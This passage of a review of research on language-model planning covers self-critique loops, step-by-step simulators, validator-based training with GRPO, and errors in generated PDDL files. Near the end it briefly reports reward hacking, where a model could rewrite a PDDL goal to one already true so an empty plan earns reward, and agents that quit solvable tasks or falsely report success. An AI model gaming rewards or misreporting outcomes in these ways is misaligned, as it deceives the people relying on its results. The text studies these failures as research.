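GPT-4's verdicts were better in ordinary Blocksworld, but its explanations were poor. Stechly and colleagues showed it 100 plans that contained an impossible action. It rejected 70 of them, but correctly identified both the action and its unmet precondition for only eight. It also rejected 25 of the 40 plans it had written itself that contained an impossible action, but explained none correctly. The improvement from 40 to 55 therefore probably came more from the extra attempts than from the criticism.

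They also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict. In the Game of 24, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 87% to 98.8%, and the self-critique loop then solved 32 problems instead of three. Step-by-step reasoning did little for the other tasks, where the loop solved 53 Blocksworld problems, five obfuscated ones and no graph colouring problems.

### How wrong verdicts add up

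A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an invalid plan that it accepts, and a false negative is a valid plan that it rejects. For Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues report that GPT-4 accepted 18.55% of invalid plans and rejected 15.48% of valid ones. (These rates are approximate. They imply that 82.4% of the verdicts were right, but the same table puts this at 71.8%.)

Suppose 40% of GPT-4's plans are valid, as in the single-attempt test. Out of 100 plans, GPT-4 would accept about 34 of the 40 valid ones and 11 of the 60 invalid ones. The share of accepted plans that are valid is then

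(0.40 × 0.8452) / (0.40 × 0.8452 + 0.60 × 0.1855) ≈ 0.75

GPT-4's approval is useful evidence that a plan is valid, raising the probability from 40% to about 75%. However, about a quarter of the plans it approves are still invalid.

The real loop did worse than this. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but only 54 (59%) of the approved plans were valid. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans.

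One reason is that a model is worse at detecting its own mistakes. Among the invalid plans used to measure the error rates, GPT-4 rejected all 100 random ones but accepted 17 of the 45 (38%) that it had written itself.

The other reason is that the loop keeps going until GPT-4 approves something. Take a problem for which GPT-4 never writes a valid plan. If it accepts each invalid plan with a probability of 18.55%, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one within 15 rounds is

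1 − (1 − 0.1855)¹⁵ ≈ 0.95

On the hardest problems, the loop would therefore nearly always end with GPT-4 approving an invalid plan. Extra rounds are harmless with a sound verifier, which never accepts an invalid plan, but they give an unreliable verifier more chances to accept one.

### Whether it helps to name the error

Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. Their results support this in three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, for example, GPT-4 did slightly better with 15 fresh attempts than with any kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, since the prompt does not grow with each failure.

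Ordinary Blocksworld is a large exception. GPT-4 solved 60 problems when the verifier's feedback was only yes or no, and 87 when it identified the first error. Identifying all the errors did not help further. The earlier study by Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller difference on 50 problems, with 37 solved after yes-or-no feedback and 43 after either kind of detailed feedback.

It may seem odd that 15 fresh attempts solved only 68 problems. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, independently of the rest, the probability of at least one valid plan would be

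1 − (1 − 0.40)¹⁵ ≈ 0.9995

and GPT-4 should have solved practically all 100. The calculation goes wrong because 40% is an average over problems that differ greatly. GPT-4 solves some of them almost every time and others almost never.

As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-4 always solves 30 of 100 problems, solves another 40 with a probability of 25% per attempt, and never solves the last 30. One attempt at each problem would then give 30 + 10 = 40 valid plans on average. Fifteen attempts would solve nearly all of the middle group, raising the total to about 69, and 25 attempts would raise it only to 70. The actual totals were 68 with 15 attempts and 72 with 25.

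Repetition therefore helps only with problems the model sometimes gets right. Feedback naming the first error raised the score to 87, so it must have helped GPT-4 with problems that fresh attempts hardly ever solved. With obfuscated names, the same kind of feedback made no difference. A message that a block is not clear may help only a model that can already respond to it correctly.

### Checking a plan as a validator would

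A later study from Google DeepMind had much more success with self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, without a validator in the loop. The study used models from October 2024, before reasoning models were common.

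Their checking prompt contains the domain file, the problem and the plan. For each action in turn, the model has to

1. copy out the action's preconditions from the domain file,
2. decide whether each one holds, and
3. apply the action and write down the resulting state.

The model then has to conclude that the plan is correct, is wrong, or does not reach the goal. VAL follows the same procedure. The prompt breaks one hard judgement into many small look-ups, and the model can read the last state from the text instead of working it out again.

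In one example, blocks b5, b2, b1 and b4 form a tower from top to bottom, and b3 stands alone. The goal is to have b3 on b2, b2 on b5, and b1 on b4. In its first plan, the model tried to pick up b2 while b3 was on top of it. In the second, it tried to lift b3 from under b5. In the third, it reached the goal after six steps but then tried to pick up b1 from the table, although b1 was on b4. The model found all three mistakes. Its fourth plan was valid, though it ended by lifting b1 off b4 and putting it back.

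In its checks, the model at one point wrote that b2 was not on the table when it was, and at another listed b3 as both clear and not clear, but neither error changed a verdict.

In the best version, the model checks each plan five times and the majority verdict is used, and a tie counts as a rejection. Without voting, the score on the 600 problems was 85.5%.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Each row of the table after the first is for a prompt with one more part removed.

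| Checking prompt | Valid at first | Valid after the loop | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, eight worked examples, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| No voting | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No domain file | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| No three-step instructions | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| No request to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

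The last prompt still asks the model to reason step by step about the plan, but lets it decide how. With this prompt, self-critique has almost no effect, and the number of calls falls because the model approves its plans sooner.

### How close this comes to a real validator

Bohnet and colleagues ran the same loop with VAL as the critic to see how much self-critique loses.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
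|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% (89.3% with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% (37.8% with voting) | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder Logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Harder Mini-Grid | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

The gap is small in several tasks but larger for the bigger Blocksworld problems, where there is more to check. In obfuscated Blocksworld there is almost no gap, but both scores are low because Gemini seldom wrote a valid plan for either critic to approve.

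Although the scores are close, VAL gives the user more reliable warning of failures. With VAL as the critic, the loop failed on about 51 of the 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the user would know which ones. With self-critique and voting, about 64 of the final plans were invalid. Most of the model's wrong verdicts were false positives, so it probably judged most of those plans valid.

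Bohnet and colleagues reply that perfect checkers are rarely available. Nobody has written down every rule for planning a holiday or scheduling meetings in a formal language, but a self-critique loop needs only a prompt. This is the best reason to want self-critique, but their experiments don't include tasks of this kind. Every task they used has a PDDL domain file, and their standard prompt includes it. Anyone with that file can run VAL, which is faster, cheaper and more reliable. Bohnet and colleagues also used a validator to confirm the verdicts in their eight worked examples, though the version without examples did almost as well.

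Of the prompts tested, the one without the domain file comes closest to a task without formal rules, and it still reached 74.4%. But the model had been given the file when it wrote the plan, and Blocksworld is one of the most familiar planning domains.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, so task size does not explain the difference, but nearly everything else about the studies differed.

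| | Stechly and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Number of problems | 100 | 600 |
| Language of the prompts | English | PDDL |
| Solved examples for planning | 1 | 16 |
| Worked examples for checking | None | Up to 8 |
| Instructions for checking | Give a verdict and feedback | Check every precondition and write every state |
| Verdicts per plan | 1 | 1 or 5 |
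| Most rounds | 15 | 10 |
| Valid plans | 40% → 55% | 49.8% → 89.3% |

Bohnet and colleagues also ran the older prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved example. In English, self-critique raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2% with the simple checking prompt, and from 20.3% to 29.7% with the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. In PDDL, it raised the score from 40.3% to 47.3% with the simple prompt, and from 39.2% to 65.0% with the step-by-step prompt.

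The same model therefore gained from less than one point to 26 points, depending on the language and the prompt. PDDL probably helps because it lists the preconditions in a form the model can copy and check one by one, whereas the English prompts spread the rules over several sentences.

The improvement also depends on the model. With the newer prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

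The DeepMind results show that a capable model can check short plans fairly well when it is given the rules and goes through them one at a time. The older studies are therefore wrong if they are taken to mean that language models cannot check plans. They are a better guide to what happens when someone simply asks a model whether its plan is right.

### Corrections collected in advance

In all these loops, the model receives feedback on the problem it is trying to solve. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) instead collect feedback beforehand on training problems and keep it in the prompt permanently.

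The model writes its plan as if recording the run of a computer program, including small questions and answers, such as which moves are possible from a given grid cell. A simulator then finds the first impossible action in the record. For example, if the model walks through a wall at cell (3,4), a line is added to the prompt stating that the possible moves from (3,4) are north and south. The prompt is finished after 60 training problems. In the test, the model gets one attempt and no feedback.

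The table shows how often DeepSeek V3 reached the goal with a valid plan, on 100 test problems per task.

| Method | 8×8 grid | 10×10 maze | Sokoban with one box | Blocksworld, 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique, five rounds | 44% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Verifier feedback on each action during the test | 45% | 5% | 0% | 51% |
| Program-like record, no corrections | 33% | 16% | 13% | 48% |
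| The same, with corrections from 60 problems | 89% | 21% | 20% | 66% |

Corrections collected in advance helped more than feedback from a verifier during the test. On the 8×8 grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections also worked far better than 20,000 characters of complete solved examples, which led to success only 9% of the time. A complete solution shows a plan that works, but the model still has to infer which moves the rules forbid.

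The corrections mainly teach the model which actions are possible. In Sokoban, 46% of its plans broke no rules, but only 20% also reached the goal. A line saying that the player can push a box east doesn't show that the box will then be stuck in a corner. The start and the goal change between test problems, but a correction about the walls around (3,4) is of little use in a maze with different walls.

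Kumar and Cohen also tested how accurate the corrections need to be. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on maze problems while a simulator located the first mistake in each plan, and the researchers varied the source of the corrections. When the simulator supplied correct ones, 57% of Haiku's plans broke no rules. This fell to 36% when the researchers randomly corrupted half of the corrections, and to 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from 2026, wrote them. Sonnet's corrections were about as useful as ones that were wrong half the time, even though it could see the whole maze and only had to state which moves were possible from one cell. This is a single experiment on one kind of maze, and models are often weak at reading grids drawn in text, so Sonnet might do better in Blocksworld.

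### Feedback after every action

A model can also receive feedback while it is still writing the plan. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) presents an early design in which the model chooses one action at a time, and a simulator carries it out and describes its effects in English. The model still has to track the rest of the state itself.

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, gave the model more control. Their simulator, PyPDDLEngine, has seven tools, which let the model load a problem, get the current state, list the possible actions, take one, review its past actions, start again, or submit a complete plan for validation.

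Claude Haiku 4.5 used a simulator to attempt 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition, with 180 seconds for each. For comparison, it also wrote complete plans without the simulator. If a validator rejected a plan, the model started over without being told why.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plans, fresh attempts | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
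| One action at a time with PyPDDLEngine | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | none |

With the simulator, the model solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once, so the difference could be due to chance. On one group of ten hard problems, the model solved two with the simulator and five without it. As with GPT-4, it was hard to improve on fresh attempts checked by a sound validator.

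The researchers compare this with programming, where feedback helps language models a great deal. When a software test fails, a coding agent learns that something is wrong with its program. A model given a list of facts about blocks learns that its last action was possible, but not whether it is any closer to the goal, so it may still take actions that make no progress even if it can always see the state.

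This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The time limit may also have contributed, because taking one action at a time is slow. The model without the simulator got through a median of 15 complete plans in 180 seconds on the problems it failed.

With the simulator, the model also failed in a new way. It stopped early on six problems because it judged them unsolvable. At least four of them were solvable, since the model found valid plans for them without the simulator.

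### Self-critique in newer models

Few published experiments test whether 2026 models can check their own plans, and the results are mixed. In the PDDLCoder study, DeepSeek v4 Flash did slightly worse when it checked and revised its plans than when it only reasoned before writing them. Reasoning models already do some checking before they answer, which may leave fewer errors for a separate check to find.

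The same model was much more useful for checking the planner's finished plans, but the mistakes were of a different kind. Those plans were already valid for their PDDL files, and the model only had to identify any that made no sense for the real task.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested critics in a setting where mistakes were final. They wrote 50 tasks in English, ten of them unsolvable, and hid the PDDL version of each from the models. A model had to return a complete plan in one half of the study and act step by step through a set of tools in the other, where a single impossible action ended the attempt.

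The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks with complete plans, but no agent in the second half solved more than 40% step by step. Acting step by step need not be harder, since an agent could have worked out a complete plan first and then carried it out. The agents could check the current state at any time but mostly acted without doing so, and most of their failures came from unmet preconditions.

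The simplest agent alternated between reasoning and acting. Adding a critic did not improve its performance, and neither did adding a memory for recording reflections on its work. Performance depended more on the model than on the method. The four models tested included older and weaker ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of 2026 may make better use of a critic.

The models in this study almost never gave up on solvable tasks, but they recognised unsolvable ones in fewer than 10% of attempts, which is the opposite of Haiku's problem of exiting early. An agent that fails to recognise an unsolvable task keeps acting until it breaks a rule, uses up its allowed calls, or falsely reports success.

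## Whether training on a validator's verdicts teaches planning

Feedback during a task doesn't change the model, so any improvement doesn't carry over to the next task. Training the model on a validator's verdicts can make the improvement last. This clearly raises scores on problems like those used in training, but it is less clear whether the model learns to plan in general or only learns patterns specific to those domains.

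### How verdicts become training material

The simplest method is filtering. A planner or a language model writes many plans, a validator removes the invalid ones, and the language model learns to imitate the rest. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, makes each word of the example plans more likely. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses verifier-certified labels in this way, but notes that the model that supplied the examples limits how good the results can be.

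Filtering also throws information away, because a rejected plan often contains several correct steps before the wrong one. Researchers can instead keep the rejected plans and use the validator to label each step.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own plans, the validator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *CARL* (2026) reports that this improves planning more than supervised fine-tuning does. One explanation it offers is that a planning problem can have many solutions, but a training set usually contains only one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards that solution, while a validator accepts any correct one.

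*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model that treats planning as finding a path through a network. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model which steps tend to occur together, even when that doesn't help it find the right path. Reinforcement learning does better mainly because the language model tries other paths.

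### One update with GRPO

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, compares several answers to the same problem. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in 2024 for training on mathematics.

Suppose a model writes three plans for the earlier example, in which block c sits on a and the goal is to have a on b. The rewards below come from *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026), which bases them on VAL's output.

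| Plan | VAL's finding | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack c a, put-down c, pick-up a, stack a b | Valid | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| unstack c a, put-down c | Executable, but goal unmet | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| pick-up a, stack a b | Failed precondition | −0.1 | −0.91 |

The advantage shows how much better or worse a plan is than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

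Here the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The update then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the first plan more likely and those of the other two less likely. (Tokens are the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time.) For each token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the plan, and let A be the plan's advantage. Training tries to increase the average of

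min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, there is nothing to gain from making a good plan's token more than 20% likelier in one update, or a bad plan's token more than 20% less likely. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. The updated model then writes new plans, and the process repeats.

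Every token in a plan gets the same advantage, so training on the second plan makes its two correct steps less likely. But the valid plan starts with the same two steps and has a larger advantage, so on balance the shared steps become more likely and stopping after them becomes less likely.

If all three plans get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Belcamino and colleagues found that an untrained model received rewards too rarely, so they gave it some supervised fine-tuning first.

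### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino and colleagues generated problems in ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Spanner and Miconic. A conventional planner solved them, and VAL checked every plan. They used 32,000 of the resulting 40,000 examples for training and the rest to monitor it. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, to write a plan directly from the domain and problem files.

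They tested it on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains and 500 from two domains absent from the training data, Rover and Briefcase. Besides ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they tried one version with obfuscated names and another with plans in a compact format without brackets or time stamps. A fourth version used the compact format for one epoch (one pass through the training data) of supervised fine-tuning, then one epoch of GRPO with three plans per problem.

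| Training | Valid plans, ten training domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, three epochs | 82.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, obfuscated names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact format, three epochs | 72.2% | 0% |
| Compact format, one supervised epoch and one with VAL rewards | 78.1% | 0% |

With VAL rewards, the model improved from 51.9% to 80.1% in the first half of the GRPO epoch and then levelled off. By then it had trained for 1.5 epochs in total, half as many as the supervised model, but this saved no time because a GRPO epoch took about five times as long as a supervised one. VAL rewards do reduce the need for a planner, since VAL can score plans for problems that nobody has solved.

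VAL rewards also gave better results than three supervised epochs in the same compact format, but only because of Blocksworld, where the supervised model collapsed to 4% and the VAL-trained model scored 92%. In the other nine domains, the supervised model averaged 79.8% and the VAL-trained model averaged 76.6%. Training with VAL rewards started from the model after one supervised epoch, so it may have avoided the collapse rather than repaired it. Results varied widely by domain. With VAL rewards, the score in Parking fell from 62% to 14%, and the score in Satellite rose from 16% to 34%.

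None of this carried over to new domains. The model had apparently learned to choose possible actions but not useful ones. Its plans for Rover and Briefcase usually had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) gives a possible reason. After fine-tuning on valid action sequences, a model's internal activations encoded which actions were possible and whether some facts were true. A model can have this information and still be unable to plan a way to the goal. The study also found that training on data that covers many different states, such as data from random walks, generally helped the model represent problems unlike those it was trained on.

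In a domain called Maintenance, the score fell from 98% with ordinary names to 0% with obfuscated ones. Belcamino and colleagues chose new random names for every problem, so the drop could come from losing meaningful names, consistent names or both.

Belcamino and colleagues ran each version once and caution that they tested only one small model on two new domains. They consider the 0% result strong evidence of a gap in their setting, but don't claim that it applies to fine-tuning in general.

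### Rewards that encourage the wrong thing

In the same study, a plan with a syntax error gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the −0.1 for a well-formed plan with a failed precondition. If two of three plans are malformed and the third has a failed precondition, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the update makes malformed plans more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the reward difference of only 0.1.

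This doesn't seem to have done any harm, probably because the supervised epoch had already taught the model the right format. A model without that preparation might learn that writing nonsense is safer than attempting a plan. Giving syntax errors the lowest reward would prevent this.

The reward of 0.1 for an executable plan that misses the goal has a similar weakness, because a plan can earn it with a single executable action. When no plan in a group succeeds, GRPO reinforces plans that wander without breaking a rule. This can't be the main cause of the wandering in Rover and Briefcase, because the models without VAL rewards also wandered.

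Researchers can also give partial credit for similarity to a known plan. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) rewarded the longest unbroken stretch that a plan shared with a reference plan, and found this the most effective of the training strategies it compared. The model can learn from this reward even when every plan it writes fails, but the reward requires a reference plan and undervalues valid plans that differ from it.

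Rewards are easier to exploit when the model writes the PDDL files itself. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to turn English descriptions into domain and problem files, and rewarded it when Fast Downward could solve them. A model can earn this reward by making the problem easier. In the Blocksworld example, it could replace the goal "on a b" with "clear b", which is true from the start, so an empty plan would be valid.

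Zhang and colleagues trained the model to do three tasks: write the files, predict whether the planner will succeed, and repair files that fail. The prediction adds to the reward for writing the files, and the reward for repairs is lower when they take more attempts. But the model learns all three tasks from the planner's results, and the planner is never given the English description.

After training, the model's files led to a plan for 70.8% of the PlanBench problems, compared with 35.5% for LLM+P using GPT-4o. The files were both solvable and faithful to the description for only 66.3% of the problems, so about one plan in 16 solved a different problem from the one described.

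### Training on each step

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used VAL to correct individual steps. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, first trains the model on valid and deliberately faulty plans, each with an explanation of why every action is or isn't possible. The model then writes its own plans, including the state before and after each action, and VAL checks every step.

The second phase first trains the model to get the steps right, using the following measure of error:

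error of one step = number of wrong facts in the new state + 0.1 × penalty

The penalty is 1 for a failed precondition or a wrong effect and 1.5 for missing the goal. For example, if the model unstacks c from a but omits "clear a" and leaves "handempty" in place, two facts are wrong. The model then trains on complete plans, with a fixed penalty for invalid plans and a smaller penalty for misjudging whether a plan is valid. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

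Training requires knowing how a small change in the model's parameters would change the error, but the count of wrong facts and the fixed penalty in these formulas don't change smoothly. Someone trying to reproduce the method would have to work out how to turn them into an update.

The table shows how many of 100 test problems per domain Llama-3-8B solved without any feedback during the test.

| Training | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Logistics |
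|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Second phase only | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both, VAL reports only valid or invalid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both, VAL gives reasons | 94 | 64 | 79 |

GPT-4 improved by similar amounts, from 35, 3 and 6 to 91, 59 and 78. Detailed feedback helped both models more than yes-or-no feedback, especially with obfuscated names. Detail had helped little in experiments that gave feedback during a task, so it may be more useful when the model can learn from it over many problems.

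Verma and colleagues describe their test domains as unseen, but their sample training prompts use Blocksworld, so the Blocksworld score is evidence of transfer to new problems rather than to a new domain. Obfuscated Blocksworld isn't a fully new domain either. These results don't contradict the 0% that Belcamino and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different kinds of transfer.

One of the sample prompts also recommends an invalid plan. The goal is to have a on b and b on c, and the explanation of a faulty plan recommends picking up a, stacking it on b, then picking up b and stacking it on c. VAL would reject this because b isn't clear once a is on it. A validator keeps invalid plans out of the training data only if someone runs it on every plan, including those in the explanations.

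### Completing and reordering plans

In *ProtoReasoning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested whether practice with formal problems improves a model's reasoning elsewhere. Their model was much larger, with 150 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token. They trained it on problems in PDDL and in Prolog, a logic programming language.

The PDDL problems came in three types:

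- In plan generation, the model writes a complete plan. VAL has to accept it, and if the task asks for the cheapest plan, its cost also has to match the best one Fast Downward found.
- In plan completion, the model fills in missing steps. VAL has to accept the result, and the given steps must keep their positions.
- In plan reordering, the model puts shuffled steps into a workable order without adding or dropping any.

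For example, the four steps that put a on b in the earlier problem work in only one order, because the hand can hold one block at a time.

The model trained by imitating reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1, not by reinforcement learning, despite the automatic checks. The researchers then had the model attempt each problem ten times and dropped those it always or never solved. After a final round of filtering, 2,424 of the original 34,123 PDDL problems remained, along with 4,196 Prolog problems. The researchers added these to 100,000 general training examples.

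| Test | General examples only | With PDDL and Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| Calling software functions | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 42.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 72.0% | 73.0% |

The improvements extend beyond the formal problems, but it is unclear whether VAL caused them. The planning and function-calling tests are internal to ByteDance, and no version of the model was trained on PDDL alone.

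A smaller experiment with Prolog suggests that the written reasoning matters. After training on Prolog versions of logic puzzles, the model attempted the same puzzles in English. It solved 54.2% when the training included reasoning and 41.9% when it did not, compared with 35.2% for a model with no such training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from imitating R1's reasoning.

### Valid plans after invalid reasoning

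If training rewards only the final plan, errors in the reasoning before it don't reduce the reward. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the study from Kambhampati's lab that replaced correct intermediate text with irrelevant text, tested whether valid plans come with valid reasoning.

Researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30-cell mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace, a record of every step of A*, a standard search algorithm. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check the trace as strictly as VAL checks a plan. The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on traces from different mazes, then trained all of them further with GRPO.

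The table shows what share of paths were valid on the kind of maze used in training and, in brackets, what share of those valid paths had a valid trace.

| Mazes and traces used in training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% (97.1%) | 89.6% (98.2%) |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% (0%) | 99.5% (0%) |
| Cave-like with loops, correct traces | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
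| Cave-like with loops, swapped traces | 89.1% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

In the cave-like mazes, GRPO made the paths much better but the traces much worse. This didn't happen in the mazes without loops, so GRPO doesn't always damage reasoning. One wrong step also makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace may be mostly right. That strictness can't explain why the swapped traces succeeded, since they had nothing to do with the maze being solved. Writing some trace clearly helped, though, because a model trained without traces on loop-free mazes found only 10% of the paths.

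These models are tiny and their traces use an artificial format, and a frontier model's English reasoning may be more closely connected to its plans. Still, the results show that a valid plan can follow invalid reasoning. PDDL-Instruct should be less exposed to this problem because VAL also checks the written states. But Verma and colleagues measured success by valid plans, so their scores don't measure how often the reasoning was valid.

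### Domain habits or a general skill

This evidence may show that models trained on a validator's verdicts learn habits specific to their training domains. Qwen-3-1.7B solved most problems in the domains it had practised on and none in the others, and changing the reward made no difference. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the model trained on loop-free mazes with correct traces found no paths in one set of cave-like mazes, before or after GRPO.

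The other reading is that larger models with broader training do generalize. The model trained by He and colleagues was far larger than Qwen-3-1.7B and improved on several kinds of task. Even in the maze study, a model trained on cave-like mazes found 40.8% of the paths in loop-free mazes, rising to 63.7% after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues' model solved 48% of the Trip Planning problems without training on them, compared with 16% for LLM+P. But LLM+P used GPT-4o, a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models also solve new competition problems with random names, but this doesn't show whether validators were used in the models' training.

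Both readings could be right if a small model trained on ten domains learns only habits, and learning a general skill takes a larger model and more domains. The studies can't settle this because they differ in model size, training data and use of written reasoning all at once.

A better experiment would vary model size and the number of training domains separately. Researchers could train a small and a large model on 10, 100 and 1,000 domains, keeping the total number of problems the same, and test them on newly invented domains before and after training. Renaming Blocksworld wouldn't be enough, because its structure would still be familiar. If training teaches only habits specific to the training domains, scores in the new domains should stay near those of the untrained model, however many domains are used in training. If training on more domains teaches a general skill, scores should rise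 with the number of domains.

The experiment would also need to compare each model with a counterpart trained to imitate a planner's solutions to the same problems, to show whether VAL's rewards add anything beyond imitation. Half of the models should write out the state after every action and half should write only the plan, since Qwen-3-1.7B may have failed in new domains partly because it couldn't write out intermediate steps.

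## Whether the formal description matches the task

A validator's verdict, whether shown to a user or used to train a model, is only as reliable as the PDDL files it is based on. Language models can make several kinds of mistakes in those files, some much harder to detect than others.

### A valid plan for the wrong domain

Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld domain file and leaves "clear ?x" out of the preconditions of pick-up:

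```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The rest of the file is correct. In the earlier example, where c is on a and the goal is to put a on b, VAL now accepts the two-step plan "pick up a, stack a on b".

| Step | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
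|---|---|---|
| 1. pick-up a | on-table a, handempty | on c a, on-table b, clear b, clear c, holding a |
| 2. stack a b | holding a, clear b | on c a, on a b, on-table b, clear a, clear c, handempty |

The plan reaches the goal in the formal description, but c would be in the way of a real hand, which might knock c off or fail to grip a.

The four-step plan, in which the hand first moves c to the table, is also valid for this domain file, since leaving out a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. If someone tested the file only with plans that ought to work, VAL would accept them all. But a planner that looks for the shortest plan would always return the faulty one, because it is two steps shorter.

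One wrong fact in the problem file can have the same result. If the domain file is correct but the model adds "clear a" to the initial state, the two-step plan is valid again.

### Errors that add plans and errors that remove them

An error in the formal description is harder to notice if it can only make more plans valid. In domains like Blocksworld, whose preconditions and goals contain no "not", such errors include leaving out a precondition or a delete effect, inventing an initial fact, and dropping part of the goal. Every plan for the correct problem still works, so the problem stays solvable and nothing looks wrong.

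The opposite errors, such as adding a precondition or leaving out an initial fact, can only make plans invalid, so the planner may find no plan. This happened in the LLM+P study when GPT-4 left out connections between tiles. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Logistics, in which a missing connection between two locations keeps a truck from moving.

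The table shows what happens with different errors in the Blocksworld example.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of a predicate | "on a" instead of "on a b" | Parser or syntax checker |
| Missing initial fact | "handempty" left out | Planner finds no plan |
| Extra precondition | stack requires the held block to be on the table | Planner finds no plan |
| Missing precondition | pick-up without "clear ?x" | Nothing |
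| Missing delete effect | unstack leaves "handempty" true | Nothing |
| Invented initial fact | "clear a" while c is on a | Nothing |
| Altered goal | "on b a" instead of "on a b" | Nothing |

With the missing delete effect, the hand can unstack c, pick up a while still holding c, and stack a on b.

Missing and wrong preconditions are common. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 103 PDDL domains and had people describe each one in English. The descriptions explain the predicates and the purpose of each action, but not its preconditions or effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given two of the domains as examples and wrote domain files for the other 101. The researchers counted 24 correct files, 12 that did not parse and 65 with errors in meaning.

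Of 91 cases classed as errors in meaning, 27 were missing or wrong preconditions and 26 were missing or wrong effects. Another 16 were unnecessary preconditions or effects, and 13 contradicted the description. The remaining nine were differences in wording that did not change the meaning, so the count of 65 faulty files may be slightly too high.

### Four levels of correctness

"Correct" can mean at least four things for generated PDDL, each harder to establish than the one before.

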